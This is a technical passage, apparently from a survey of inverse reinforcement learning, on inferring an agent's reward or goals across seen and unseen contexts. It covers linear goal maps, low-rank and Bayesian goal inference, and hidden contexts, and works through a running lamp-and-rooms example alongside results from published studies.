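Knowing what an agent will do is also not enough to know how well off it will be. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that identifying a change in welfare requires stronger conditions than identifying a change in behaviour. The free constants for red and blue, for example, affect how well off the agent is but not what it does.

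### Deciding when the candidates disagree

If the rewards that fit the data predict different behaviour, an economist can report the range of predictions. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study how much a researcher can learn from this range. Someone building a robot, though, needs a single policy and must choose it on grounds other than fit to the data.

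*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes three common approaches. A designer can pick any reward that fits the observed behaviour, guard against the worst reward that fits, or minimise the average loss over all rewards that fit. Lazzati and Metelli prefer the average, but it depends on how the designer weights the rewards. Giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others before any data come in, so they bound the values that the rewards produce instead of the rewards themselves.

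Minimising the average loss then amounts to planning with a single reward, the centroid of the rewards that fit. For a soft-optimal agent that visits every state, the centroid is again the logarithm of the policy. For an exactly optimal agent, the centroid in each state the agent visits is 1 for the action it takes and 0 for the others. This is the reward that gave every deterministic policy a trivial goal map.

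The centroid therefore favours repeating the agent's actions. In one simulation, the expert moved right for a few steps on a grid and stopped. In the new grid, each action had the opposite effect, so the action that used to lead right led left. The policy based on the centroid largely replayed the expert's actions, whereas an agent trying to reach a particular square would have reversed them. Lazzati and Metelli use their weighting only to choose a policy, and do not assume that the expert's reward came from it. The resulting policy can be badly wrong as a prediction of what a goal-directed agent will do.

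Villin and colleagues bound the loss from using a learned reward in a new environment by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The second depends on how sensitive behaviour in the new environment is to features of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, so more demonstrations do not reduce it. This second term is zero if there are no such features, much as in Theorem 11.

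Simulations by Villin and colleagues show how much the second term can matter. Each learner saw 100 demonstrations, and they measured its largest shortfall across 1,000 unseen environments. When the available environments were uniformly diverse, a reward learned in only one of them fell short by 0.18, compared with 0.15 for copying the expert's policy, so learning a reward does not by itself make behaviour easier to transfer. Spreading the demonstrations over ten environments reduced the learned reward's shortfall to about 0.03.

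Other agents can serve as the environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a strategy and a soft-optimal follower who responds to it. The leader wants to know the follower's reward only to choose a better strategy. Suppose a ranger patrols the north and the south of a park equally often (another derivation). One poacher doesn't care about rangers, and another loses 5 by meeting the ranger and gains 5 by avoiding the ranger. Both would split their time evenly, since every choice averages 0. If the ranger moved north for good, the second poacher would mostly go south, while the first would still split their time evenly.

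Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games no amount of data collected under one fixed leader strategy guarantees the leader a nearly optimal choice. Their algorithm instead varies the leader's strategy to elicit informative responses from the follower. The leader's shortfall from the optimum shrinks roughly as 1/√K after K interactions, and no algorithm can improve on that rate in general. The follower's reward can remain partly unknown, as long as the unknown part would not change what the leader should do.

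### Seen and unseen contexts

For a goal map, these results apply within each context, provided the agent stays in that context throughout. An observer who has seen a soft-optimal agent under a red lamp in one house can predict how it will respond under red to a known payment or the loss of an action. If they have seen it under red at two discount factors, they can predict its behaviour under red at a third. These predictions don't require knowing how the agent compares red with blue.

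The same is not true of a green lamp that nobody has ever switched on. Any reward could still be the one for green, so green fails the test of adding nothing. Predicting behaviour under the green lamp therefore requires an assumption that links green to the other colours.

In the windy grid, the reward may depend on the wind direction, which is an exogenous input. Behaviour in the new environment could still be predicted because the four experts' policies covered every wind direction, and the new environment changed only how often each one occurred. Behaviour under a fifth wind direction would have been as unpredictable as behaviour with the green lamp.

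An observer also cannot always predict how an agent would behave with a goal borrowed from a familiar context. Kalouptsidi and colleagues analyse what happens when one type of agent receives another type's payoffs, as when an economist asks how one generation would have worked with the preferences of another. In the lamp example, this means asking what the agent would do under red if it had its blue goal. If the dynamics are the same under both colours, it would do what it does under blue. If they differ, the answer generally depends on rewards that the data do not determine. Kalouptsidi and colleagues also prove that if only one action's reward carries over, the observer cannot predict the behaviour even when the dynamics are the same.

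An agent's behaviour in a familiar context can also be hard to predict if it depends on the agent's goal in a context the observer hasn't seen. If a red lamp can turn green while the agent is on its way to the next room, the agent's choice under red depends partly on what it wants under green. An observer who has only seen the agent under a lamp that stayed red cannot predict that choice, even after a thousand observations.

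## Assumptions that tie the goals of different contexts together

A common way to link an unseen lamp colour to the familiar ones is to assume that the reward changes linearly with a numerical description of the context.

### A reward that is linear in the context

Belogolovsky and colleagues describe each context by a list c of d numbers, none of them negative, that add up to 1. They describe each state s by a list φ(s) of k known features. The reward is

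R(s) = cᵀWφ(s),

where W is an unknown table with d rows and k columns. Multiplying c by W gives the weight that the agent puts on each feature in that context. Each row of W holds the weights for one pure context, and every other context is a mixture of the rows. Recovering the goal map then means finding d × k numbers, however many contexts there are.

Suppose the lamp in the house can blend red and blue, so that (1, 0) is pure red, (0, 1) is pure blue and (0.5, 0.5) is half of each. The west room is warm, the east room is bright, and the attic has 0.6 units of both warmth and light. Doors connect all three. Under pure red the agent gives warmth a weight of 1 and light a weight of 0, and under pure blue the weights are 0 and 2. (The calculations on this house are derivations, as before.)

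A learner that wants to find W starts with a guess. It observes a context and the expert's behaviour there, computes the policy that would be optimal if the guess were right, and adds up how much of each feature the two policies collect, with the usual discounting. Call these totals μ̂ for the learner's policy and μ* for the expert's. The loss is the average over contexts of

cᵀW(μ̂ − μ*).

This is how much more reward the learner's policy would collect than the expert's if the guess were right. It is never negative, because the learner's policy is optimal for the guess. It is zero only if the expert's policy is also optimal for the guess in every context that can occur.

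With any fixed policy in place of the learner's, this expression is linear in W. The loss is the maximum of these linear functions over all policies, so it is convex, and any local minimum is also a global one. The loss has no gradient where the best policy changes, but Belogolovsky and colleagues show that the learner can use a subgradient instead. For one context, this is a matrix with the entry cᵢ(μ̂ⱼ − μ*ⱼ) in row i and column j.

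For example, suppose a learner guesses that warmth has a weight of 0 and light a weight of 1 under every colour. The lamp is red, γ is 0.9 and the episode starts in the attic. The expert goes west and the learner's policy goes east, so the expert collects 9 more units of warmth and 9 fewer units of light. The loss is 9, and the subgradient is (−9, 9) in the red row and zero in the blue row. Subtracting 0.05 times the subgradient changes the red weights from (0, 1) to (0.45, 0.55), and one more step of the same size makes the learner prefer the west room.

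A mistake under a lamp blending red and blue would have changed both rows at once, so what is learned in one context affects the others. A green component would add a third row, which no episode under red and blue light would change. Linearity therefore helps with new blends of familiar colours but not with a new colour.

If W must lie in a ball of radius 1, the loss of the average guess after T contexts exceeds the minimum by at most the order of √(dk)/((1 − γ)√T). If the entries of W must be non-negative and add up to 1, the factor √(dk) in this bound drops to √log(dk). The learner needs only one recorded path per context, rather than the expert's whole policy, because the random errors average out. Cutting the paths short leaves a small error that does not average out.

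### Explaining the expert without finding the map

A loss of zero means that the learned map explains the expert's behaviour, but not necessarily that it is the true map. A table of zeros also has zero loss, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero, so the constraint on W needs to exclude it. The ball contains the zero table, but the paper's update rule excludes it by rescaling W to length 1 after each step. Requiring the entries to add up to 1 also excludes it. Belogolovsky and colleagues justify the constraints by pointing out that multiplying the reward by a positive constant does not change the policy. However, requiring non-negative entries does more than fix the scale, because it rules out features the agent dislikes.

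Excluding zero is not always enough (this is also a derivation). If the features are one indicator per room, a table with equal entries gives every room the same reward in every context, so it also has zero loss for any behaviour, and it can be scaled to satisfy both constraints. The same trivial map exists in the paper's grid-world experiment, which uses one indicator per square. The problem does not arise when warmth and light are the only features, because no combination of them other than zero gives all three rooms the same reward.

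The paper's other method starts with an ellipsoid that contains every table with entries between −1 and 1. The learner acts on the table at the centre, which is initially zero. If its policy falls short of the best one by more than ε under the true reward, the expert demonstrates what to do. The demonstration yields an inequality that rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner replaces it with the smallest ellipsoid containing the remaining half. Each cut reduces the volume by at least a fixed factor, but the ellipsoid always contains a small region around the true table W, so the number of cuts is limited. Even if an adversary chooses the contexts, the learner is more than ε from optimal in at most O(d²k² log(dk/((1 − γ)ε))) rounds. For a table of four numbers, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the explicit bound in the proof is about 295 rounds.

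This method avoids the zero table because the expert judges the learner's performance by the true reward, which requires more than passive observation of behaviour. The bound limits the number of mistakes but not the distance between the centre and the true W. Once the learner acts well enough in every context that comes up, the corrections stop, and a wrong table can remain indefinitely.

### What a blended lamp reveals

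An exactly optimal agent's behaviour reveals at best the direction of its weights. Under pure red that direction is (1, 0), and under pure blue it is (0, 1), so the rows of W could be (a, 0) and (0, b) for any positive a and b. In the half-and-half context, linearity implies that the weights are (a/2, b/2). The agent's true weights there are (0.5, 1), which have direction (1, 2). An observer who learns this direction can conclude that b is twice a, which means the agent cares twice as much about light under blue as about warmth under red.

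This comparison was impossible for an exactly optimal agent under a lamp of fixed colour, and it depends entirely on linearity. If c₁ and c₂ are the shares of red and blue, the true weights are (c₁, 2c₂). Without linearity, another agent could have the weights (c₁, 2c₂)/(c₁ + 2c₂), which always add up to 1, so it cares equally about its goals under pure red and pure blue. Its weights point in the same direction as the first agent's in every context, so the two agents always behave alike if they are exactly optimal.

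Even the direction of the weights usually cannot be identified, because an environment with finitely many policies usually narrows them only to a cone. The table shows the reward per step in each room.

| Share of blue | Weights on warmth and light | West | Attic | East | Agent goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | west |
| 0.4 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.8 | attic |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | east |
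| 1 | (0, 2) | 0 | 1.2 | 2 | east |

Under the half-and-half lamp, the agent prefers the east room to the attic. If neither weight is negative, this only means that the weight on light, b, is at least 1.5 times the weight on warmth, a.

Adding contexts can narrow the cone even if the house stays the same. As the share of blue rises, the agent switches from the west room to the attic at 25% and from the attic to the east room at about 43%. At the second switch it must value light exactly 1.5 times as much as warmth, which again gives b = 2a.

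The two switches together also test linearity. If the map is linear with these rows, the ratio of blue to red light at the later switch must be 2.25 times the ratio at the earlier one, whatever a and b are. If the agent switched at 25% and 60%, the factor would be 4.5, and no such map would fit. Passing the test would not confirm that b is twice a, since the agent whose weights add up to 1 also passes it.

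The switches also illustrate why learning a reward can generalise better than copying behaviour. The weights change gradually with the colour, while the best room changes abruptly, so a learner that copies behaviour needs examples close to each switch. Belogolovsky and colleagues make this argument and prove a related result for unseen contexts. If the dynamics are the same in every context, the learner can score its old policies under the new weights and, in each state, take the action that scores highest under any of them. Its total reward then falls short of the best possible by an amount at most proportional to the distance from the new context to the nearest old one. In the blended-lamp house with γ = 0.9, having old policies at every tenth of the scale keeps the shortfall below 2, when the best totals range from 7.5 to 20. The bound covers the reward lost by not planning afresh for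 each blend. It assumes that the map W is correct, so it does not cover losses caused by errors in W.

### Doctors treating sepsis

Belogolovsky and colleagues tested their method on hospital records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They began with a simulator built from such records, where the expert was optimal for a known map. Their method generalised to new patients from few examples. A network trained to copy the expert's actions matched almost all of them for patients in its training data, but needed far more data to do well on new patients. The learned policies earned nearly as much total reward as the expert while often choosing different actions, so a high reward did not mean that the learner had found the expert's policy.

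They then used 14,591 real treatment records, with one decision every four hours. The context was seven facts about the patient, including age, weight and whether the patient was on a ventilator at the start. The state was one of 5,000 clusters of changing measurements such as blood pressure. The action was one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Nobody knows the doctors' true rewards, so they tested how often each method correctly predicted the dose level for patients not in its training data.

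| Method | Correct dose level |
|---|---|
| Reward from a neural network that takes the context as input | 83.74% |
| Reward linear in the context | 45.17% |
| Copying the doctors' actions with a neural network | 73.12% |

The linear map, to which the guarantees apply, did worst by a wide margin. This is evidence against linearity, at least for these seven facts in the form the researchers used. The form matters because a reward that is linear in age is not linear in the logarithm of age. In one simulation, the true reward jumped at a certain age, and a neural network learned the jump easily.

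Belogolovsky and colleagues interpret the neural network's result as a sign that doctors personalise treatment. That is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence that the doctors' goals vary, because it did not include a network of the same kind with one reward for all patients. The model of how patients respond to treatment also varied with the context, and a doctor with a single goal would still treat patients differently if they responded differently.

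### Known features and a fixed vector

Rolland and colleagues give an exact test of whether features make a soft-optimal agent's goal identifiable. Their Theorem 7 assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the state and action, and that the observer sees the agent in two environments. The rank test's matrix gains one column per feature. If the features can express a constant reward, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2|S| + d − 1. If they cannot, the required rank is 2|S| + d, and the constant is identifiable too.

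They applied the theorem to the firm-investment model, which had failed the rank test without features. This time they assumed that the reward depends on only three features: the firm's sales, the capital left after depreciation, and investment. The rank reached its maximum of 803 = 2 × 400 + 3, and the calculation recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1 exactly. The features rule out the context-specific constants because no combination of the three depends on productivity alone.

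Economic theory supports this choice of features, and a firm's accounts report sales and capital. But the simulated firm's reward was built from these features, so the success shows that they are sufficient for identification, not that real firms care about nothing else. Exact data could refute the assumption, because with 20 actions there are 16,000 equations for 803 unknowns. A missing part of the reward would usually leave the equations without a solution, although a missing bonus for productive years would still go undetected.

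*Contextual Inverse Optimization* (Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel, 2021) extends the idea of a fixed set of weights to almost any kind of decision. An expert picks an option x from a set to minimise the cost c*·f(x), where f turns each option into a list of features. The observer knows the set and f, which may change with every decision, but doesn't know the vector c*, which never changes. The linear goal map is a special case (a derivation) in which the options are policies and c* is the table W written as one long list, with the signs reversed to turn rewards into costs.

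Each choice rules out every vector under which some other option would have been better, so the remaining candidates form a cone. Besbes and colleagues measure the uncertainty by the angle α between the axis and the edge of the narrowest circular cone that contains these candidates. If α is below 90 degrees, a decision-maker who uses the axis as a guess for c* falls short of the best option by at most sin α, on a scale where the largest possible shortfall is 1. In the house, choosing the east room under the half-and-half lamp leaves a cone of non-negative weights about 34 degrees wide, so α is about 17 degrees and the shortfall is at most about 0.29.

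Using the axis again after each new decision can still fail badly. When the candidates form an irregular shape, the axis may lie on its boundary, and each new observation may then rule out only a small part of the set while the decision-maker keeps making the same mistake. Besbes and colleagues solve this by replacing the irregular set with a smoother cone that contains it, so the total shortfall over T decisions grows only with log T. As with the ellipsoid method, this guarantees good decisions but may leave c* partly unknown.

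If no vector satisfies all the inequalities, then either c* changed, the observer has the wrong f, or the expert made a mistake. Besbes and colleagues assume an expert who never errs, so one mistake can exclude the true vector. But a wrong f does not always produce a contradiction. Suppose an observer ignores the lamp and sees the agent choose the west room under red and the east room under blue. One kind of fixed vector still fits, in which the agent dislikes warmth and light equally and so is indifferent between the two rooms and avoids the attic. The observer can reject a fixed vector only by knowing that the agent likes at least one of the two features.

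### Few switches and few patterns

The methods so far need features specified in advance. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) instead assumes that the goal map is simple. The context is the time step in a task with a known deadline. A soft-optimal agent has a reward that may differ at each step, and it takes later rewards into account when it plans.

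One version assumes that the reward changes as rarely as possible. The algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending each stretch of time for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour in it, and then starts a new stretch. Shehab and colleagues prove that this finds the smallest possible number of switches in polynomial time.

For any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, there is a sequence of rewards that fits it, so data cannot refute the assumption outright. But an explanation explains less the more switches it needs, as with the number of rankings that Kalai and colleagues count.

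In a 5 × 5 grid where the goal switched five times over 50 time steps, the algorithm found all five switches when it had the exact policy. It needed 8 million recorded paths to find all five from data, and with 200,000 paths it found 1.1 on average. The algorithm allows for sampling error by accepting any reward that approximately fits the data, so with little data it treats a changing goal as constant.

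The other version assumes that the rewards at all steps are mixtures of a few unknown features, so the matrix of rewards, with one column per time step, has low rank. Shehab and colleagues simulated an agent rewarded for being at home and at a source of water, with weights that drifted over time. To find the simplest rewards, they minimised the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, because minimising the rank itself is too hard. The recovered rewards predicted behaviour well in new grids with walls or sticky squares. Different sets of features can produce the same rewards, so they had to align the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them.

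Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the low-rank assumption to behaviour. They observe many soft-optimal agents with different rewards in one environment, and call each reward a task. Each task has a row of log-odds comparing each action's probability with that of a reference action in the same state. They assume that these rows are weighted sums of k shared patterns. Low-rank rewards would not guarantee low-rank log-odds, because planning is not linear.

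Suppose lamp colours stand for tasks and a single pattern is enough. Under red, the log-odds of heading west are 2 in the west room and 1 in the attic. Under blue, they are −2 in the west room, and nobody has seen the agent in the attic. The pattern implies log-odds of −1 there. If there were two patterns, visits to the attic under one colour would not be enough to infer the missing value. In general, the tasks in which the agent visits a given state must together cover all the patterns. Tran and colleagues tested this by deleting data from the tasks that contributed most to one direction in certain states. The errors grew mainly in that direction, and grew less when they deleted the same amount of data from other tasks.

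The experiment compared the method with fitting each task separately, on 128 tasks with 500 decisions each. The scores are correlations between a task's recovered and true rewards in states not visited in that task.

| Simulated domain | Shared patterns | Each task separately |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on a highway | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Collecting objects in four rooms | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Recommending items to users | 0.78 | 0.18 |

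To get a unique reward, Tran and colleagues assume that the average reward over actions is known in every state. They adjusted the true rewards in the same way before scoring, so the correlations don't reflect any error in that assumption.

An observer can check the low-rank assumption because the log-odds are estimated from behaviour. Actions that the shared patterns fail to predict would count against it. In the simulations, assuming too few patterns made the results gradually worse, while assuming too many did little harm. All the environments were synthetic, so the simulations don't show whether real people's goals share a few patterns.

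Once the patterns are known, a new task needs only k numbers, but estimating them still takes some data from that task. The method uses only the names of tasks, not descriptions of them, so it cannot predict behaviour under a green lamp without data from that lamp. The linear map can predict behaviour under a new blend without such data, but it has to assume how the description relates to the goal.

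### Fixed preferences and changing salience

Context may change how much a feature matters while the underlying preference stays the same. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) propose this in *Context Matters* for robots that learn from people. A robot arm may pass close to a cold stove but should keep away from a hot one. The person has the same preference for safety over speed in both cases, and the heat only makes the distance from the stove more important.

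Their method replaces each feature with a calibrated version that depends on the feature and the rest of the state. When the stove is off, for example, every distance from it should get the same value. To learn this, the robot shows a person two situations and asks which one respects a given feature better, or whether they are equal. It then asks which situations the person prefers overall and learns one set of weights for the calibrated features. With simulated users, the method needed a tenth as many preference questions to match the accuracy of methods without this structure. It was up to 15% more accurate when only five to ten such questions were available. These counts exclude the earlier questions about features, but the other methods had equally many training questions at that stage.

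In one study, 12 people each answered 100 questions about how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and 100 about a stove's heat. They then rated the uncalibrated feature and models trained on their first 25, first 50 or all 100 answers. All the trained models scored significantly better than the uncalibrated feature, and ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 answers. Six of the 12 shared a general pattern for sharpness and seven did for heat, while the rest had their own patterns. An observer who assumes that everybody's goal map has the same shape would therefore be wrong about many of the participants.

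The study supports the idea that people can teach a robot how context affects a feature. It did not test whether people's preferences stay fixed. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues cite a hypothesis from cognitive science that people build values from features whose importance shifts with context, but behaviour in a single task cannot confirm it. If the reward for keeping away from the stove is a preference weight times a salience, only the product affects what the person does, so doubling the weight has the same effect as doubling the salience.

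Comparing two tasks could refute the assumption (another derivation). Suppose a person in a hurry cares half as much about distance from the stove as about speed when the stove is on low, and equally about both when it is on high. The heat has doubled the salience of distance. On a relaxed day, the same person cares 1.5 times as much about distance as about speed on low. If heat changes only the salience of distance, the ratio on high must be 3. If it stays at 1.5, the effect of heat depends on the task, and the person's goals do not split into a fixed preference and a salience that varies with the stove.

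## Bayesian goal inference with seen and unseen contexts

An observer who assumes that a goal map is linear or has few switches rules out every other map. Bayesian inference allows weaker assumptions. The observer gives each candidate goal a prior probability, then raises or lowers it based on the agent's actions.

### Planning in reverse

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed Bayesian goal inference as a model of how people understand each other's actions. Suppose a woman walking down a street stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind, or she may have finished one errand and be rushing to the next. Her movements fit both explanations, so Baker and colleagues call the problem of inferring goals from actions ill-posed and argue that solving it takes strong prior knowledge of what people want.

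Their observer starts with a list of possible goals and a prior probability for each. A planning model then gives the probability of every action under every goal. In their mazes, the agent incurs a penalty for each step until it reaches its goal, so it tends to take short routes, but it sometimes errs. Finally, the observer applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each goal by the probability of the observed actions under that goal and rescaling the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior.

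In the two-room house, the list contains two goals, "west" and "east". Under either goal, the action that ends in the target room is worth 1 more than the other. The agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β = 1/λ = 2, so a higher β means less noise. It therefore takes the better action with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88 and the worse one with probability 0.12. If the agent ends up in the west room, the odds in favour of "west" rise by a factor equal to the ratio of these probabilities, which is e², or about 7.4. As before, the calculations on the house are derivations.

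| Actions seen, all ending in the west room | Probability of "west" if the prior was 50% | Probability of "west" if the prior was 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 7% |
| 2 | 98% | 36% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 80% |
| 4 | 99.97% | 97% |

An action that ends in the east room divides the odds by 7.4, which cancels one of these observations. An action that is equally likely under both goals leaves the odds unchanged. For example, an agent that starts in a porch may have to open the front door to reach either room. If opening the door mattered more under one goal, the odds would change slightly. With a value difference of 2 under "west" and 1 under "east", the probabilities of opening it are 0.98 and 0.88, and the odds rise by a factor of 1.1.

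Baker and colleagues showed people animations of agents moving through mazes and compared their judgements with the predictions of models that used different priors. Some priors allowed only a single fixed goal, while others let the goal change on the way or include subgoals. Inverse planning predicted the judgements well, but people seemed to use different kinds of goal in different situations. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, had already used inferred goals to predict what an agent would do in a new situation or after the constraints had changed.

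### Where the posterior stops

If the true goal is on the list and the planning model is right, the evidence builds up quickly. In the house, the logarithm of the odds grows by an average of 0.88 × 2 − 0.12 × 2 = 1.52 per action, so ten actions typically produce odds of about four million to one.

If two goals give every observed action the same probability, Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged. Goals are therefore only partially identifiable in Bayesian inference, because the posterior concentrates on the set of goals that predict the same observed behaviour as the true one and keeps the prior odds within that set.

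The blue-lamp agent goes east with probability 0.8 when γ is 0.9. Suppose an observer considers the three readings of this behaviour and starts with a probability of 70% that the agent likes the east room, 29% that it likes the actions that end there, and 1% that it is after a reward on entry that is followed by a loss one step later. Seeing a million actions at γ = 0.9 would leave these probabilities unchanged, but seeing ten moves east in a row at γ = 0.5 would raise the third to about 18%.

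The posterior can therefore strongly favour one goal over another only because the prior did. The observer can check this by comparing the odds between the two goals before and after seeing the data. If the odds are the same, the data have not distinguished those goals.

A different problem arises if the observer's list of goals is incomplete. Suppose the house has an attic and the agent wants to be there, but the list contains only "west" and "east". Going to the attic, or staying in it, delays arrival by one step under both goals, so the odds between them never change. The observer could notice the mistake only by checking how probable each action was, because the agent keeps taking actions that had a probability of 11% under either goal.

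### Carrying evidence from one colour to another

For a goal map, the prior becomes a conditional prior, P(goal | context), which gives the probability of each goal under each lamp colour. If the observer treats the colours as independent, actions under red change only the probabilities for red. The probabilities for green stay at their prior values until the observer sees actions under green.

To learn about green from the other colours, the observer needs a prior that connects them. A simple one assumes that some unknown share of all colours sends the agent west, and that every share is equally likely in advance. If the observer has established that eight colours all mean west, the probability that a ninth does too is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 90%, by Laplace's rule of succession. If the ninth colour does mean west, the observer learns this faster, because a single action to the west under that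 colour raises the probability to 98.5%, compared with 88% for an observer who ignores the other colours.

The guess may be wrong if the eight colours were all shades of red and the ninth is blue. If blue means east, the observer needs two actions to reach 86% for "east", whereas an observer who ignored the other colours would reach 88% after one. Bad pooling therefore does little harm if the observer goes on to see actions under blue. If blue never comes up, the 90% guess stays wrong and more data of the same kind makes it worse, since after 98 shades of red the observer would be 99% sure of the wrong goal. The rule treats the colours as interchangeable, which is reasonable only if the observed ones are a fair sample. A prior under which similar colours tend to have similar goals would give a less confident guess about blue, but it depends on the measure of similarity, much as a parametric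 goal map does.

Complete pooling, which assumes one goal for all colours, is far worse. Suppose the lamp takes a random colour before each action, red meaning west and blue meaning east, and the observer considers only "always west" and "always east". Each action is equally likely to multiply or divide the odds between them by 7.4, and these changes usually don't cancel out in a finite record. After 100 actions, the observer is more than 99.9% sure of one of the two wrong answers about three times out of four, and which one depends on chance.

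Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, tested Bayesian inference of contexts in simulated robot tasks. Their agent is given a ranking of its objectives for each context, but must infer which context applies in each state. For instance, a taxi should put comfort first when it carries a passenger over potholes and speed first in ordinary traffic. The agent uses ten expert trips to infer which contexts would have led to the expert's action in each state. For states that no trip visited, it uses a uniform prior and breaks ties by a fixed order of priority.

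With the learned map, the agent reached its goal 97% of the time in the underwater sampling task, 96% in the warehouse task and 63% in the taxi task. With the true map, it reached its goal every time. Rustagi and colleagues attribute the failures to wrongly assigned contexts and expect more expert data to help.

### Bad planners and unlisted goals

An observer also has to allow for agents that plan badly. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It uses up its first key to get closer to the gem, without realising that it needed to collect two other keys first. A model that assumes every goal stays achievable cannot explain this failure.

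In their model, the agent searches for a plan until a randomly drawn budget runs out. It then follows the best partial plan and searches again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens. The observer's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, keeps a set of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. With every new action, it extends the plans that have run out and gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the action. It can also drop unlikely guesses and propose new ones. The algorithm therefore doesn't need to compute a complete policy for every goal in advance.

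In a pilot study, eight people watched ten trajectories and judged the agent's goal as it went along. The algorithm's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with their average judgements, compared with 0.51 for a standard Bayesian method that assumes the noise is in individual actions. The standard method is slow to react when an agent turns back because it treats undoing a step as a fairly likely slip.

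The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret. In a computer-security task with 20 possible goals, the new algorithm ranked the true goal first in 87% of cases after three quarters of the actions. The standard method did so in only 5%, which is chance, but a version of it that was given in advance the states the agent would visit scored 100%. Much of the difference therefore came from the difficulty of computing policies in a huge state space. On trajectories produced by five people, the new algorithm ranked the true goal first about three times out of four.

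All these tests used lists of 3 to 20 goals. For people, the list is practically endless. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) asked how an observer comes up with candidate goals. In their experiment, 100 people watched someone stack lettered blocks and guessed which word they were spelling. It could be any English word of three to eight letters, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities in each of 16 scenarios.

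Their model proposes words that complete the letters stacked so far, then uses inverse planning to discard those that don't fit the person's moves. If someone puts an i on top of n and k, the model might propose "pink". If they then put a t on the p, "pink" still completes the letters, but someone trying to spell it would be unlikely to cover the p.

To compare the model with people, they measured how far the two sets of probabilities overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1.

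| Method | Overlap with people's guesses |
|---|---|
| Proposals filtered by inverse planning | 0.33–0.36 |
| Exact Bayesian inference over all the words | 0.31 |
| Proposals alone | 0.30–0.32 |
| Other people's guesses | 0.44 |

The filtered model came closest to people when it kept only two guesses at a time, though the differences are small. When the first few blocks suggested a misleading word, the model also reproduced people's characteristic mistake of holding on to it for longer than exact inference would. As a prior, raw word frequencies from everyday text fitted people's guesses poorly, and much flatter frequencies fitted better. People apparently use a different prior for word games than for ordinary language, so theirs is a conditional prior too.

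Some systems now use a language model to propose hypotheses. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a model generates 20 hypotheses about a colleague's taste in food, and inverse planning weighs them against her choices. In the paper's example, this method gave the highest probability to her true preferences, while a baseline without inverse planning put 62% of the probability on three hypotheses about plain or comfort food.

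*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose goals and score how well each fits a cook's actions and stated wishes. Boiling pasta is equally useful for a red sauce and a white one, so a robot that sees the cook do it can't tell which sauce is the goal, but it can ask. The robot asks a question when its uncertainty, measured by entropy, exceeds a penalty for interrupting, which is highest just after a question. In cooking tasks, it made significantly fewer mistakes than methods that used only actions or only language.

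### When the observer cannot see the lamp

So far the observer has known the colour of the lamp. If the record contains only rooms and actions, the observer sees a mixture of the agent's policies under red and under blue, weighted by how often each colour occurs.

Suppose again that β is 2, so the agent takes the action that ends in the current target room with probability 0.88. If the lamp is red in half of the episodes, half of all actions end in the west room, and the agent seems to have no goal. If the lamp is red in 80% of episodes, the share of actions that end in the west room is 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 73%. An agent that always wants to go west, with β of about 1, would produce the same share. An observer who sees one action per episode but not the lamp can't tell an agent with two goals from an agent with one goal and twice the noise, no matter how many episodes there are.

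If the colour lasts for a whole episode, a second action from the same episode helps distinguish the two agents, because the agent with two goals tends to repeat itself while the noisy agent's mistakes are independent of each other.

| Two actions in one episode | Two goals, hidden lamp | One goal, more noise |
|---|---|---|
| both end in the west room | 62% | 53% |
| one ends in each room | 21% | 40% |
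| both end in the east room | 17% | 7% |

An observer who sees two actions per episode can detect that something is hidden but can't determine what it is. The middle column would look the same if the lamp were red in 70% of episodes and the agent went west with probability 0.93 under red and 0.26 under blue. The observer has three unknowns: the share of red episodes and one probability for each colour. Two actions per episode supply only two independent frequencies. A third action supplies the missing one and distinguishes the two cases, because all three actions end in the west room in 54.7% of episodes in the original case and 56.5% in the alternative. By the same count, ten hidden colours require at least 19 actions per episode.

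Even then, the observer learns only that there are two kinds of episode, not which kind has the red lamp. The rewards behind each recovered policy also remain as ambiguous as they would be if the lamp were visible.

Repetition is useful only if the context persists. If the lamp takes a new random colour before every action, independent of the previous one, successive choices are also independent, and an observer can never distinguish the agent with two goals from the noisy one.

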